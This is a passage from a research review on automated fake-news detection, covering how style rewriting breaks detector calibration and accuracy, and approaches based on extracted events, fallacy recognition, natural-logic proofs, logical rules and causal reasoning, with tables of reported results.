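A detector can pass rewritten articles it is unsure about to a human moderator, but this safeguard misses errors made with high confidence. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) measured the confidence of three models on the same rewritten articles. The models, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, have 7 to 8 billion parameters and were not trained for the task. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original articles and on the most damaging of the four rewritten test sets.

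| Model | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.4% → 33.3% | 59.6% → 32.8% | 86.9% → 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.7% → 32.2% | 62.3% → 31.4% | 88.7% → 40.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.4% → 36.7% | 58.5% → 35.7% | 77.3% → 40.3% |

All nine results after rewriting are significantly below 50%, which is about what a model would score by guessing or by calling every rewritten article fake. If LLaMA-3-8B always gave one of the two answers, its 37.1% on LUN means that it flagged true articles as fake 26 percentage points more often than false ones. It relied on style enough that reversing the style made it wrong more often than right.

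The researchers used the expected calibration error to measure how closely confidence matched accuracy. To calculate it, they sorted verdicts into bands by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its band. If 60 verdicts have 90% confidence and 54 are right, the gap is zero. If another 40 have 80% confidence and 20 are right, the gap is 0.30, and the overall error is 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12.

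LLaMA-3-8B had a calibration error of 0.016 on the original LUN articles, which puts its average confidence at about 87%. Across the four rewritten sets, its calibration error averaged 0.335 and its accuracy averaged 49%. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was still about 82%, only about five points lower than on the originals.

Singh and colleagues traced this by reading off the model's provisional answer after each layer, or successive stage of its calculation. On original articles, an answer emerged about two thirds of the way through the layers, confidence rose too high, and the last layers lowered it. On rewritten articles, confidence stayed high through the last layers while accuracy stayed at or below chance.

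They also compared each training article with two sober rewrites and two sensational or emotional ones. Sober rewriting changed the calibration error by −0.03 to +0.10 across the nine combinations of model and dataset. Sensational rewriting raised it by 0.22 to 0.40 and cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level. This resembles the invented event B described earlier, in which fear makes true posts as sensational as false ones.

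Singh and colleagues themselves identify the most important missing experiment, which is to test the models on an unrelated task, such as topic classification, using the same rewrites. The sensational versions may be less like the models' training text, or GPT-3.5's versions may be unusually alike. A general difficulty in classifying the rewrites would not explain the below-chance results well, since it would push accuracy towards 50%, but it could account for much of the difference between sober and sensational rewriting.

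### Why sober rewriting can change so little

Lai's results for newer models seem to conflict with this. Of the four models described earlier, only DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged true entertainment news clearly more often than true hard news. If style caused the gap, rewriting entertainment stories in the style of hard news should shrink it. Lai tried this with 50 true stories.

DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged five of the stories before the rewrite and five after, correcting three mistakes and making three new ones. GPT-5.2 flagged 11 before and 16 after, correcting two mistakes and making seven new ones. GPT-5.2's increase could easily be chance, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is known to change its answers when asked the same question twice, so we can't conclude much about style from either result. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few mistakes on either version.

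Besides changing the tone, the rewrites shortened the average story from 231 words to 139 and kept only about half of the names of people, places and organisations. Lai checked ten rewrites by hand and judged that nine preserved the key facts well enough. A shorter story with fewer names may give a model less to recognise, which could cancel out any benefit from a more sober tone.

The more important difference is that Lai only made true stories more sober. Singh and colleagues also found that sober rewriting did little harm, and nearly all the damage they measured came from sensational rewriting, which Lai did not try. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) tested both directions. A language model made articles positive, negative or neutral without changing the facts, and LLaMA-3.1-8B then judged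 whether they were true or fake. The percentages below, calculated from the paper's counts for GossipCop, cover 792 true and 792 fake stories.

| Version | True stories flagged | Fake stories flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 34% | 54.4 |
| Neutral | 20% | 25% | 48.7 |
| Positive | 51% | 55% | 52.3 |
| Negative | 54% | 64% | 54.3 |

Making true stories neutral left the rate of false alarms unchanged, just as it did for DeepSeek-V3.2. Making them emotional in either direction more than doubled it. Whether a rewrite removes or adds emotion therefore explains much of the apparent conflict. Neither Lai nor Singh and colleagues tested any of the newer models on sensational rewrites, so we can't tell from their results how much model strength matters. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had low error rates on real gossip, much of it already emotional, which suggests that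 stronger models don't necessarily treat a vivid tone as a sign of falsehood, though some of these old stories may have been in their training data.

Most of this effect is not visible in the macro F1 column. Negative rewriting changed F1 by only 0.1 points but changed LLaMA-3.1-8B's verdict on 40% of the stories. The model caught more fakes but also wrongly flagged more true stories, and the two effects cancelled out. A small fall in F1 is therefore poor evidence that a detector ignores style. How often individual verdicts change is a better measure, but few of these studies report it.

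Neutral rewriting reduced the number of fakes caught from 267 to 201. It also lowered F1 on PolitiFact from 72.7 to 59.3, a bigger drop than positive or negative rewriting caused. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found that rewriting GossipCop articles in a sober style slightly raised accuracy. The two studies used different versions of LLaMA and different articles, and they also differed in the question they asked the model and how they produced the rewrites. Their results do not show which of these differences explains the conflicting findings.

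The rewriting may again have changed facts as well as style. An expert compared 30 rewritten PolitiFact articles with their originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions kept the facts, but three of the negative ones did not, mostly because the model altered quotations. A true article with an altered quotation may no longer be true, so some of the apparent false alarms on negative stories could be correct. But positive rewrites preserved the facts more often than negative ones and raised false alarms nearly as often.

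### Robust to one rewrite, fragile to another

Tahmasebi and colleagues also tested detectors trained for the task on true articles made negative in tone and fake articles made positive. RoBERTa's F1 fell by 21.5 points on PolitiFact and 16.1 on GossipCop, while SheepDog's fell by 11.5 and 6.4. SheepDog's consistency training reduced the effect of emotional tone but did not eliminate it.

SheepDog failed badly on the neutral GossipCop articles. It flagged 96% of the fake stories and 93% of the true ones as fake, for an F1 of 39.6. This is surprising, because its training included neutral rewrites by GPT-3.5. It may have learned to ignore the style variation in those rewrites but not the different variation in these articles. As with events, a detector's success on the rewrites used in training doesn't guarantee success on new ones.

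Tahmasebi and colleagues propose an alternative, AdSent, which fine-tunes LLaMA-3.1-8B on emotionally neutral versions of the training articles and neutralises each new article before classifying it. AdSent scored 87.8 on the neutral PolitiFact articles and 78.3 on the neutral GossipCop ones. It also beat SheepDog on Wu and colleagues' restyled PolitiFact articles, with F1 scores of 84 to 88 compared with 80 to 82. AdSent uses a much larger language model than SheepDog, so the neutral training may not explain all of the improvement.

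A further test trained both detectors on PolitiFact and tested them on LUN. SheepDog scored 66.3 on the original LUN articles and 59.7 on neutral versions, compared with 93.0 when Wu and colleagues trained it on LUN itself. AdSent did better on both versions. Both collections deal mainly with politics, but their compilers gathered and labelled the articles differently, and SheepDog's resistance to restyling was clearly not enough for it to transfer well between them.

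### Planting a shortcut and reversing it

The experiments described so far changed the style after training. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead controlled what detectors could learn during training. They used 16 datasets and two kinds of test, both of which reverse the relation between a cue and the label.

One kind of experiment uses existing texts unchanged, so unfamiliar machine-written prose cannot explain a detector's failure. The researchers sorted the texts by sentiment, style, topic or perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. They then chose training and test items so that, for example, most false items were negative in training but positive in the test. For comparison, they trained another detector on a random sample of the same size.

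The table gives the accuracy of DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on PHEME.

| Cue | Random training sample | Relation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.7% | 31.0% |
| Style | 85.4% | 70.7% |
| Topic | 79.7% | 64.1% |
| Perplexity | 82.5% | 42.1% |

These are large losses on the breaking-news tweets that researchers use most often to test transfer between events, and sentiment mattered more than general style. The numbers may be imprecise, because the sentiment percentages match 26 and 9 correct answers out of 29, which suggests a very small test set. Results also varied between datasets. On GossipCop, reversing sentiment raised accuracy from 47.6% to 57.1%, while reversing perplexity cut it from 79.1% to 25.6%.

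The other kind of test used LLaMA-3-8B to plant a cue in the text. For example, the false training items might be made formal and the true ones informal, with the pairing reversed in the test. Averaged over the 16 datasets, the five detectors trained on labelled items scored between 77% and 80% in ordinary tests, but between 6% and 19% with a planted difference in sentiment, tone or vocabulary. Three of the five used methods designed to reduce bias. Detectors trained on items with planted sentiment also became better at classifying the sentiment of unrelated texts.

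A detector can score as low as 6% only if it learns the planted cue very well and then applies it in the wrong direction. The experiment gives detectors an almost perfect cue and later reverses it, which is unlikely to happen in a real event. It shows that ordinary training favours an easy cue over whatever else is in the text. It does not measure how strong such cues are in real collections, and the test on unaltered texts is better for that purpose.

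The accuracy of Mistral and LLaMA-3, two language models without task-specific training, hardly changed. It was only 54% and 59% at the start, and between 52% and 57% afterwards. Wan and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but the models had little accuracy to lose, and they had no chance to learn the planted cue because they had never seen the training items. The result does not contradict Singh and colleagues' finding that similar models can follow style, because that study tested associations the models already had, on articles where their initial accuracy was much higher.

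People who checked the rewritten items agreed with the original true or false label 91.2% of the time, so most rewrites seem to have preserved whether the item was true. Attempts to imitate an author's age or gender mostly failed, and detectors trained on those texts lost only a few points.

The proposed remedy is again to rewrite every text before training the detector and before testing it. Paraphrasing worked best against planted vocabulary, raising BERT's accuracy from 7.0% to 63.4%. Summarising worked best against planted sentiment, but no detector exceeded 51% accuracy. When the planted cue had little effect, rewriting lowered accuracy by a few points, possibly because it sometimes altered the facts.

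### Extracting the event from the article

A detector could also separate an article's content from its style and judge the content. *FACTGUARD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attempted this. A language model extracts an article's topic and main events, and another model comments on whether they make sense given common knowledge. A smaller network combines the extracted content and the comments with the original text, and learns how much weight to give the comments.

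The full detector reached a macro F1 of 0.801 on Weibo21 and 0.805 on GossipCop, slightly above the best earlier method in the comparison. The researchers also trained versions that used only some of the inputs.

| Input | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| Extracted events only | 0.690 | 0.769 |
| Common-sense comments only | 0.678 | 0.698 |
| Everything except the original text | 0.718 | 0.773 |
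| Everything except the extracted events | 0.772 | 0.779 |
| Everything | 0.801 | 0.805 |

On GossipCop, the extracted events were as useful as the whole article, so the article's style seems to have added little. On Weibo21, extraction lost something useful, which may have been style or facts dropped when the model condensed a short post. On both datasets, the detector did best when the original text was included, so it could still use style.

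The extraction also leaves some style in the text. In one published example, a post about a doctor's trip to Beijing, the extracted "content" still includes "He is the brightest star—salute to him!" The researchers required each extract to score high on a numerical measure of its similarity in meaning to the original, but two sentences can score high even when they differ in one crucial detail, such as whether a bridge is open or closed.

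These scores come from test articles that were newer than the training articles but had not been restyled. They support using extracted events as an additional input, but they do not show whether the extraction protects a detector when someone changes the style.

### Keeping the style and changing the facts

A detector that relies on content should also detect changes to the facts when the style stays the same. The collection of 6,798 false news stories in *Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. Language models wrote the stories, most of them from claims that Snopes had checked. Some stories are entirely made up, expand on a false statement, or imitate an existing article. Others start with true facts and distort a detail, put a true claim in the wrong context, or invent a context for it. Further revision made the stories more convincing, sometimes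 by adding true statements or made-up authorities.

Two researchers each checked 480 early drafts and agreed on 93.5% of them. Excluding refusals, openly fictional stories and stories that corrected the falsehood, 96% of the sample met the standard.

Even language models that reason step by step before answering scored nearly perfectly only on complete fabrications, and they remained unreliable when a small falsehood was surrounded by accurate information. The same model wrote the first drafts for every strategy except imitation, so recognising machine prose can't easily explain why fabrications were much easier to catch than distortions. The difference probably lies in the content, since a reader has many chances to notice something implausible in a wholly invented story but may have none in a true story with one wrong detail.

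Every story in the collection is false, so a high detection rate does not rule out frequent false alarms on true news. The results still limit the case for ignoring style. A detector that ignores tone can still miss an altered date or a misplaced quotation, because the text alone does not show the correct date or where the quotation belongs.

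## Fallacies, proofs and logical rules as signals

If wording cannot reveal an altered date, a detector has to judge whether a claim follows from other information. Researchers have tried recognising fallacies, building proofs from evidence, and applying logical rules to the answers to general questions. Each approach has one part that should work for any event, such as a list of bad argument forms, and another that converts the text into a form the first part can use. Either part could cause the detector to fail on a new topic.

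### Recognising a fallacy in a new topic

A fallacy is a common error of reasoning, and many have the same form whatever the subject. In *Logical Fallacy Detection*, Jin, Lalwani and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone who notices that it rains whenever they wash their car and concludes that washing it affects the weather. They found the same error in a newspaper article whose writer reasoned that global warming saves lives because deaths from extreme weather had fallen over the past century. Both arguments have the form "A occurred together with B, so A caused B". A program that learned this form from the car example should recognise it in the article.

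Jin and colleagues built two datasets. LOGIC contains 2,449 examples of 13 types of fallacy, mostly from quiz websites for students. LogicClimate contains 1,079 examples from news articles about climate change. The researchers trained the language model Electra on LOGIC and tested it on both datasets.

They also built a version that relies more on the argument's form. It finds phrases in an argument that mean the same thing and replaces them with placeholders. "If Joe eats greasy food, he will feel sick. Joe feels sick, so he must have had greasy food" becomes roughly "If A, then B. B, so A." It then compares the result with a standard form for each fallacy. The table gives micro F1, which pools the decisions on all types, so common fallacies count more than rare ones. Random answers score 12 on LOGIC.

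| Classifier | LOGIC | LogicClimate | LogicClimate, after further training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electra | 53.3 | 22.7 | 23.7 |
| Electra with argument forms | 58.8 | 27.2 | 29.4 |

Both versions lost more than half their score on climate articles. Attention to form helped by about the same amount on both datasets, which suggests that something about form transferred. Further training on climate examples hardly helped, so the unfamiliar subject is unlikely to explain the whole loss. However, there may have been too few of these examples to make a difference.

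The mix of fallacies also changed. "Intentional fallacy" makes up 6% of LOGIC and 26% of LogicClimate, and the form-based classifier was already poor at detecting it, with an F1 of 26 on LOGIC. If the classifier's F1 for each type had stayed the same, the new mix would still have lowered its average from about 55 to 47, roughly a quarter of the actual fall.

This category has no single form to learn. According to *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026), it includes shifting the burden of proof, moving the goalposts and the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, which have different structures. *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments* (2022) left it out when grouping the fallacies into four broader classes, because its examples were too ambiguous to assign.

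The reading step was also part of the problem. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their placeholders work when an argument repeats its terms clearly, but often fail on journalistic prose. A news article may leave the premise or conclusion unstated, while a quiz question usually puts them side by side. Even on LOGIC, the placeholders accounted for only two points of the improvement, most of which came from describing each fallacy to the model by its form instead of its name.

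The easiest fallacies to detect were appeals to popularity and personal attacks, both with an F1 of about 79. Jin and colleagues suggest that the first can be recognised by words for majorities and the second by insults. These are largely clues in the wording. The classifier did worst on deductive fallacies, such as the argument about Joe, which are among the types that depend most on form. Its F1 on them was only 26. *Flee the Flaw* (2024) annotated the logical structure of 400 LOGIC arguments and found that the language models of the time also had difficulty identifying that structure.

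Recognising some fallacies also requires information from outside the text. *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree* (2024) defines cherry picking as selectively presenting partial evidence, which a reader can recognise only by knowing what the writer left out. The paper also renames one category and merges two others to make datasets compatible, so a lower score on another dataset can partly reflect a change in definitions. *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (2023) counts 28 fallacy types across five datasets.

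Every example in LOGIC and LogicClimate is a fallacy, so these tests measure whether a program can identify the type of fallacy, but not whether it would mislabel a sound argument as one. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) adds valid examples and translates each text into a formal language with symbols for words such as "all", "and" and "not". But the valid examples come from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on photo captions, while the fallacies come from quiz questions and news articles. A detector could therefore separate the two by recognizing the kind of text, without assessing any reasoning.

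Two newer benchmarks make the task more realistic. MAFALDA (Helwe et al., 2024) combines material from earlier datasets, marks where each fallacy occurs and accepts more than one answer where annotators could reasonably disagree. Missci (Glockner et al., 2024) uses health claims that misrepresent real scientific studies. A model receives the claim and an accurate statement of what the study found, and must supply the faulty assumption that connects them, which is closer to what fact-checkers do. Both mainly test language models without special training, so they do not measure how much a detector's performance drops on a new topic.

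### Building a proof from evidence

A proof connects a claim to evidence instead of judging the argument on its own. The obvious method is to translate both into a formal language and have a program check whether the claim follows from the evidence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, warns of "silent mistranslation", in which the proof is valid but answers a different question. Natural logic avoids the translation by working directly on the words. *QA-NatVer* (2023) describes this as the main attraction of natural logic, because translation into formal representations is prone to error.

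Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021), in *ProoFVer*, use natural logic in three steps. A language model splits the claim into short phrases and matches each to a phrase in the evidence. It then assigns a relation to each pair:

- Equivalence: the two phrases mean the same.
- Forward entailment: the claim's phrase follows from the evidence, as "a football club" follows from "a professional football club".
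- Reverse entailment: the evidence is too general to establish the claim's phrase.
- Negation: one phrase is the exact opposite of the other.
- Alternation: the phrases cannot both apply, though neither might. A book can't be both a novel and a short story, but it could be a play.
- Independence: none of these relations holds.

Finally, a simple machine reads the relations in order. It starts at "supported" and stays there after an equivalence or a forward entailment. From there, a negation or an alternation moves it to "refuted", and a reverse entailment moves it to "not enough information". Independence moves it to "not enough information" from either state. A second negation moves it from "refuted" back to "supported", but it can't leave "not enough information".

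Suppose a post about the flood claims "the Ash Street bridge is closed to traffic", but the police have written "the Ash Street bridge is open to traffic".

| Claim | Evidence | Relation | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| the Ash Street bridge | the Ash Street bridge | Equivalence | Supported |
| is closed | is open | Alternation | Refuted |
| to traffic | to traffic | Equivalence | Refuted |

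The final verdict is "refuted". The machine's rules don't mention bridges or floods, so they apply unchanged to an epidemic. But the language model has to detect that "open" excludes "closed", and a new topic may require information the model lacks.

Krishna and colleagues trained ProoFVer on about 145,000 claims from FEVER, a dataset based on Wikipedia. It scored 79.5% on the FEVER test, barely above the 79.2% of the best ordinary classifier using the same retrieved evidence. ProoFVer's advantage was larger on Symmetric FEVER, a dataset designed so that wording that hints at the answer in FEVER no longer helps. ProoFVer was 89.1% accurate on FEVER claims when given the correct evidence and 81.7% accurate on Symmetric FEVER, while CorefBERT, an ordinary classifier, fell from 88.3% to 68.5%. Building proofs therefore seems to have made ProoFVer rely less on such wording.

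New topics were much harder. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) tested ProoFVer on claims about climate, science and health, and on HoVer, a set of more complex Wikipedia claims. It compared ProoFVer with the language model Llama3-8B, asked directly for a verdict, and with the paper's own system, Zero-NatVer, which builds similar proofs by asking Llama3-8B questions and needs no training on fact-checking data. The table gives macro F1 scores.

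| Method | Climate | Science | Health | HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoFVer, trained on FEVER | 40.7 | 45.6 | 57.8 | 57.1 |
| Zero-NatVer | 46.0 | 54.6 | 69.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama3-8B asked directly | 51.3 | 52.8 | 78.2 | 55.3 |
| Best system trained on the same dataset | 75.7 | 71.1 | 85.9 | – |

The reading step seems to account for these results. Zero-NatVer uses essentially the same logic as ProoFVer but a newer language model, and it did better on all four datasets. When Strong and colleagues tested Zero-NatVer on the scientific claims, it scored 20.6 with Llama2-7B and 57.5 with Llama2-70B, although the logical rules were identical. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that fact-verification models generalised better after further training on specialised text, which does not change what counts as support or refutation.

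But the proofs did not make the verdicts more accurate overall. Asking Llama3-8B directly gave an average score of 59.4, compared with 57.5 for Zero-NatVer. Strong and colleagues point out that Llama3-8B may have been trained on some of these datasets, which would help direct answers most. The proofs also depend on the model's broader judgement. Llama3-8B is given the whole claim and all the evidence when it matches phrases, and it adds a note on whether each match supports or refutes the claim. Without these notes, accuracy on health claims fell from 70% to 55%.

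A proof's main advantage may be that people can check it. Volunteers shown ProoFVer's proofs, with the symbols put into plain English, predicted its verdict correctly 82% of the time, compared with 69% for those shown only the retrieved evidence.

Some errors come from the logic itself and would occur on any topic. ProoFVer marked the claim that the television series Psych "is neither a drama nor comedy" as supported, although the evidence called it a comedy drama. It treated "neither" and "nor" as two negations that cancelled out. It also wrongly labelled a claim that North Vietnam existed only from 1934 to 1940 as having not enough information, after comparing each year separately with the dates in the evidence, 1945 and 1976. Krishna and colleagues say natural logic cannot represent such ranges. In a third case, ProoFVer ignored the word "mistakenly", which reversed the meaning of the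 claim.

### Combining answers to general questions

*TELLER* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases its logical rules on eight yes-or-no questions (predicates) drawn from the published procedure of a fact-checking team in Hong Kong, such as "Is the background information in the message accurate and objective?" and "Is there an improper intention?" A language model answers each question, and the system converts the probability the model assigns to "yes" into a number from −1 to 1. For example, 80% becomes 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

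A second program learns from labelled articles how to combine the answers. Its rules join conditions into groups with "and", then join the groups with "or". One rule it learned for GossipCop, which could apply to any topic, was that a story is false if its background information is not accurate and objective.

Liu and colleagues trained the system on two of three datasets and tested it on the third. The table gives accuracy for the system, with Llama2-13B answering the questions, and for RoBERTa. "Own" means training on the dataset used for testing, and "new" means training only on the other two.

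| Test dataset | RoBERTa, own | RoBERTa, new | TELLER, own | TELLER, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 posts | 97.1% | 64.6% | 87.3% | 85.1% |
| PolitiFact | 89.0% | 52.2% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| GossipCop | 82.7% | 47.5% | 74.5% | 70.9% |

RoBERTa did better than TELLER on familiar data but lost more than 30 points on each new dataset, while TELLER lost no more than four. This is strong evidence that TELLER's approach transfers between topics, although its macro F1 on GossipCop was only 60.9, so accuracy overstates its performance there.

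This success came mainly from the language model's answers, and the logical rules were not essential to it. Liu and colleagues also gave the same answers to a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that treats each answer as separate evidence. Its average accuracy on the new datasets was 77.6%, compared with 78.5% for the logical rules, and its average macro F1 was slightly higher (76.5 against 75.1).

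Three of the eight questions ask the model more or less directly whether the message or its main claims are true or false, so TELLER's result partly restates the model's own judgement. With Llama2-7B, TELLER was 81.6% accurate on the COVID-19 posts, while asking the model directly gave 81.8%. With Llama2-13B, asking directly gave only 57.5%, and learning how to combine the model's answers raised accuracy substantially. COVID-19 was also not a new event for these models, because their training data extended well into the pandemic.

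A learned rule can compensate for a language model's reading errors. One of the GossipCop rules counted adequate background information against a story. Liu and colleagues considered this unreasonable and removed the condition by hand, but performance hardly changed. They then found that Llama2-13B had answered that most real stories lacked adequate background information. The rule fit these wrong answers, and might not work with a model that answered the question correctly.

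The researchers tested additional questions that GPT-3.5 had suggested, including whether a report contained logical fallacies. With Llama2-13B, these questions changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +1.4 points when training and test data came from the same dataset. Other questions concerned spelling and inflammatory language, so the result doesn't show the effect of the fallacy question alone.

A more recent system gives weaker evidence of transfer. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) presents a neurosymbolic model, which combines a neural network with concepts people can read. The model adds an article's genre, its topic and counts of 23 persuasion techniques to a numerical summary of the article's vocabulary. The researchers trained it to separate propaganda from mainstream news about the war in Ukraine, and held back articles from training in several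 ways. The last column below is inferred from their published scores.

| How they chose the test articles | Vocabulary only | With added concepts | Always "propaganda" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 79.5% | 78.1% | 79.5% |
| New sources | 20.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Mainstream sources with new political leanings | 79.5% | 69.9% | 79.5% |
| Mainstream sources with lower credibility | 20.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |

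Faye and colleagues interpret the average gain of about 27 points as greater robustness. But the vocabulary-only model appears to have labelled every article propaganda in two tests and none in the other two. With the added concepts, the model no longer failed in the second way, but it never did better than a program that always answers "propaganda".

The system also has no explicit rule whose transfer could be tested, because it feeds the concepts into an ordinary neural network. Another classifier identifies the persuasion techniques, and several of these, such as loaded language and repetition, are stylistic. All the articles concern one conflict, so the experiment tests transfer to new sources but not to new events.

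### Good arguments for false claims, and bad arguments for true ones

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if those premises are false. Someone could post, "Water is always poisonous below a burst dam. This town is below a burst dam. So its water is poisonous." The argument is valid but its first premise is false, so a program that checks only for fallacies would not flag it. Systems such as ProoFVer address this problem by taking their premises from trusted evidence, where it exists.

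Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that a logically sound conclusion, one that follows validly from true premises, can still mislead. For example, if a government will raise tariffs on France by 10%, it follows logically that tariffs will rise by 10% "for either France or some other European countries", because the first option is true. But most readers would infer, without support, that other countries might be affected.

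Chan and colleagues propose that a language model should list what readers are likely to infer from a claim so that a logical system can check each inference, but they did not test this. They respond to the objection that people who spread falsehoods rarely write such contorted sentences by arguing that automated systems could learn to write them to evade logical filters. Nandi, Sundriyal and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychology of Falsehood*, give a more ordinary example, the headline "A doctor dies after receiving the second dose of a vaccine". It was accurate, but it left out the cause of death and encouraged readers to blame the vaccine.

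Conversely, people often defend true claims with bad arguments. In one LOGIC example, the reason given for driving on the right is that the law requires it, "and the law is the law". The argument is circular, but in many countries the advice is correct. Jin and colleagues suggest removing fallacious claims before fact-checking to reduce the workload, but this would discard true claims like this one.

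It is safer to treat a fallacy as a reason to check a post. Like sensational wording, fallacies help identify posts worth checking only if they are more common in false posts than in true ones. The study of fact-checks by Glockner and colleagues did not examine the reasoning behind true claims, so it can't show whether fallacies are more common in false posts or whether any such difference is stable across events.

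### Teaching people to recognise a technique

Psychologists have direct evidence that inoculation, which warns people about a misleading technique before they encounter it, can transfer between topics. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) explained the use of fake experts with an example from tobacco advertising. Participants then read misinformation that used the same technique to cast doubt on the scientific consensus about climate change, and the warning largely neutralised its effect.

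*Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) found that exposing a speaker's technique reduced the damage about as well as correcting the facts. The rebuttals addressed the same topic as the misinformation, so the study did not test transfer to other topics. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek et al., 2022) tested short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. Viewers became better at recognising these techniques in posts on other subjects, by about five percentage points in a test on YouTube.

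Learning to recognise a technique may not make people better at telling true posts from false ones. If people who used to believe 80% of true posts and 40% of false ones now believe 60% and 20%, they have become more distrustful but no more discerning. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) found this pattern when they reanalysed studies of inoculation games. But a later meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues (2025) found better discernment without a general increase in distrust.

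Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested inoculation on true and false headlines, with and without emotional manipulation. Inoculation helped people recognise the manipulation, but it helped them tell true headlines from false ones only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

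## Causal relations as a signal and causal correction of bias

A false causal claim need not contain a fallacy, because its author may not offer an argument. Someone who posts "The vaccine caused the outbreak" only asserts a cause, so a detector has to compare the claim with evidence. Some research on causality in misinformation detection studies this comparison. Other research uses causal inference, a set of statistical methods for separating causes from associations, to stop a detector from relying on an article's topic, names or publisher. A detector corrected this way may never examine the causes and effects mentioned in a text, so its success would not show that causality transfers in the sense Ding and colleagues suggested.

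### Comparing a claimed cause with the evidence

*Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy, 2025) describes a system built at the French research institute EURECOM for claims that mention a causal relation. The system distinguishes four relations between events: causing, preventing, enabling, and intending to cause. In the paper's main example, the claim is "Taking the vaccine prevented infection", and the evidence is that vaccination set off an immune response, which stopped the virus spreading through the body. A system that looked for a direct link between the vaccine and infection in the evidence would not find one. EURECOM's system breaks both the claim and the evidence into triples.

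| | First event | Relation | Second event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Taking the vaccine | prevents | Infection |
| Evidence, step 1 | Taking the vaccine | causes | Immune response |
| Evidence, step 2 | Immune response | prevents | Infection |

The two steps in the evidence combine into "taking the vaccine prevents infection". The claim has the same direction, from vaccine to infection, and the same relation, so the evidence supports it. If the immune response had made infection more likely, the steps would combine into "causes", which contradicts "prevents". Two "prevents" in a row count as "causes", like a double negative.

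These rules don't mention vaccines and would apply unchanged to a flood, but they are not always valid. For example, if a burst dam causes an evacuation and the evacuation prevents drownings, the same rule wrongly implies that the burst dam prevents drownings. Rebboud and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers still debate whether causes combine in this way, but adopt the rule as a common assumption.

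The system also has to extract and compare events correctly. A language model trained on 2,696 news sentences extracts the triples, and another model measures how similar the events in the claim are to those in the evidence. Two similar events count as opposites if a sentiment classifier rates one as positive and the other as negative. The researchers chose this method after testing it on five contradictory pairs, where it identified the polarity correctly 80% of the time. The verdict therefore depends partly on tone, and an alarmed report and a calm one can differ in sentiment without contradicting each other.

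Rebboud and colleagues tested the system on 1,759 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web, and 1,183 from FEVEROUS, which uses Wikipedia. With the better of two methods for linking events, it gave a verdict on 37% of the AVeriTeC claims and 62% of the FEVEROUS claims, and 52% of its verdicts were correct in each dataset. Always choosing the more common label would be correct for about 60% of all the claims in each. The claims it answered may have had a different mix of labels, but these scores are no evidence that it did better than this baseline.

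The rules also covered few claims. When the researchers checked 765 AVeriTeC claims by hand, only 60 (8%) had suitable evidence. Even on these, the system's F1 was 0.50, while GPT-4o mini, an old, small language model, had a macro F1 of 0.67 with the same evidence. GPT-4o mini may have seen some of the claims in training.

Some of the errors came from missing background knowledge. For the claim that 5G causes infertility, the evidence was that non-ionising radiation does not cause infertility, but the system had no information that 5G uses such radiation. That fact is easy to look up, but the equivalent fact about a new virus may not be known yet.

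### The steps between cause and effect

People often assert a cause without giving the steps that would let a reader check it. *CHECKWHY* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 19,596 items built from such claims. One claim is that military crises reduced the purity of silver in the denarius, a Roman coin. In the supporting chain, the crises led to a financial crisis, the state responded by issuing more currency, and the coins then contained less pure silver.

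GPT-4 wrote the claims and evidence, which people then edited and filtered. Each claim appears three times, once with evidence that supports it, once with evidence that refutes it and once with insufficient evidence. A detector therefore can't use the common shortcut of predicting the label from the claim's wording. The table gives accuracy on the supported and refuted items, where guessing would score 50%. CodeT5+ is a model trained on code as well as ordinary text.

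| Model | Given starting evidence | Also given the chain | Had to build the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.9% | 88.0% | – |
| CodeT5+ | 65.6% | 79.3% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 62.5% | 72.8% | 57.0% |

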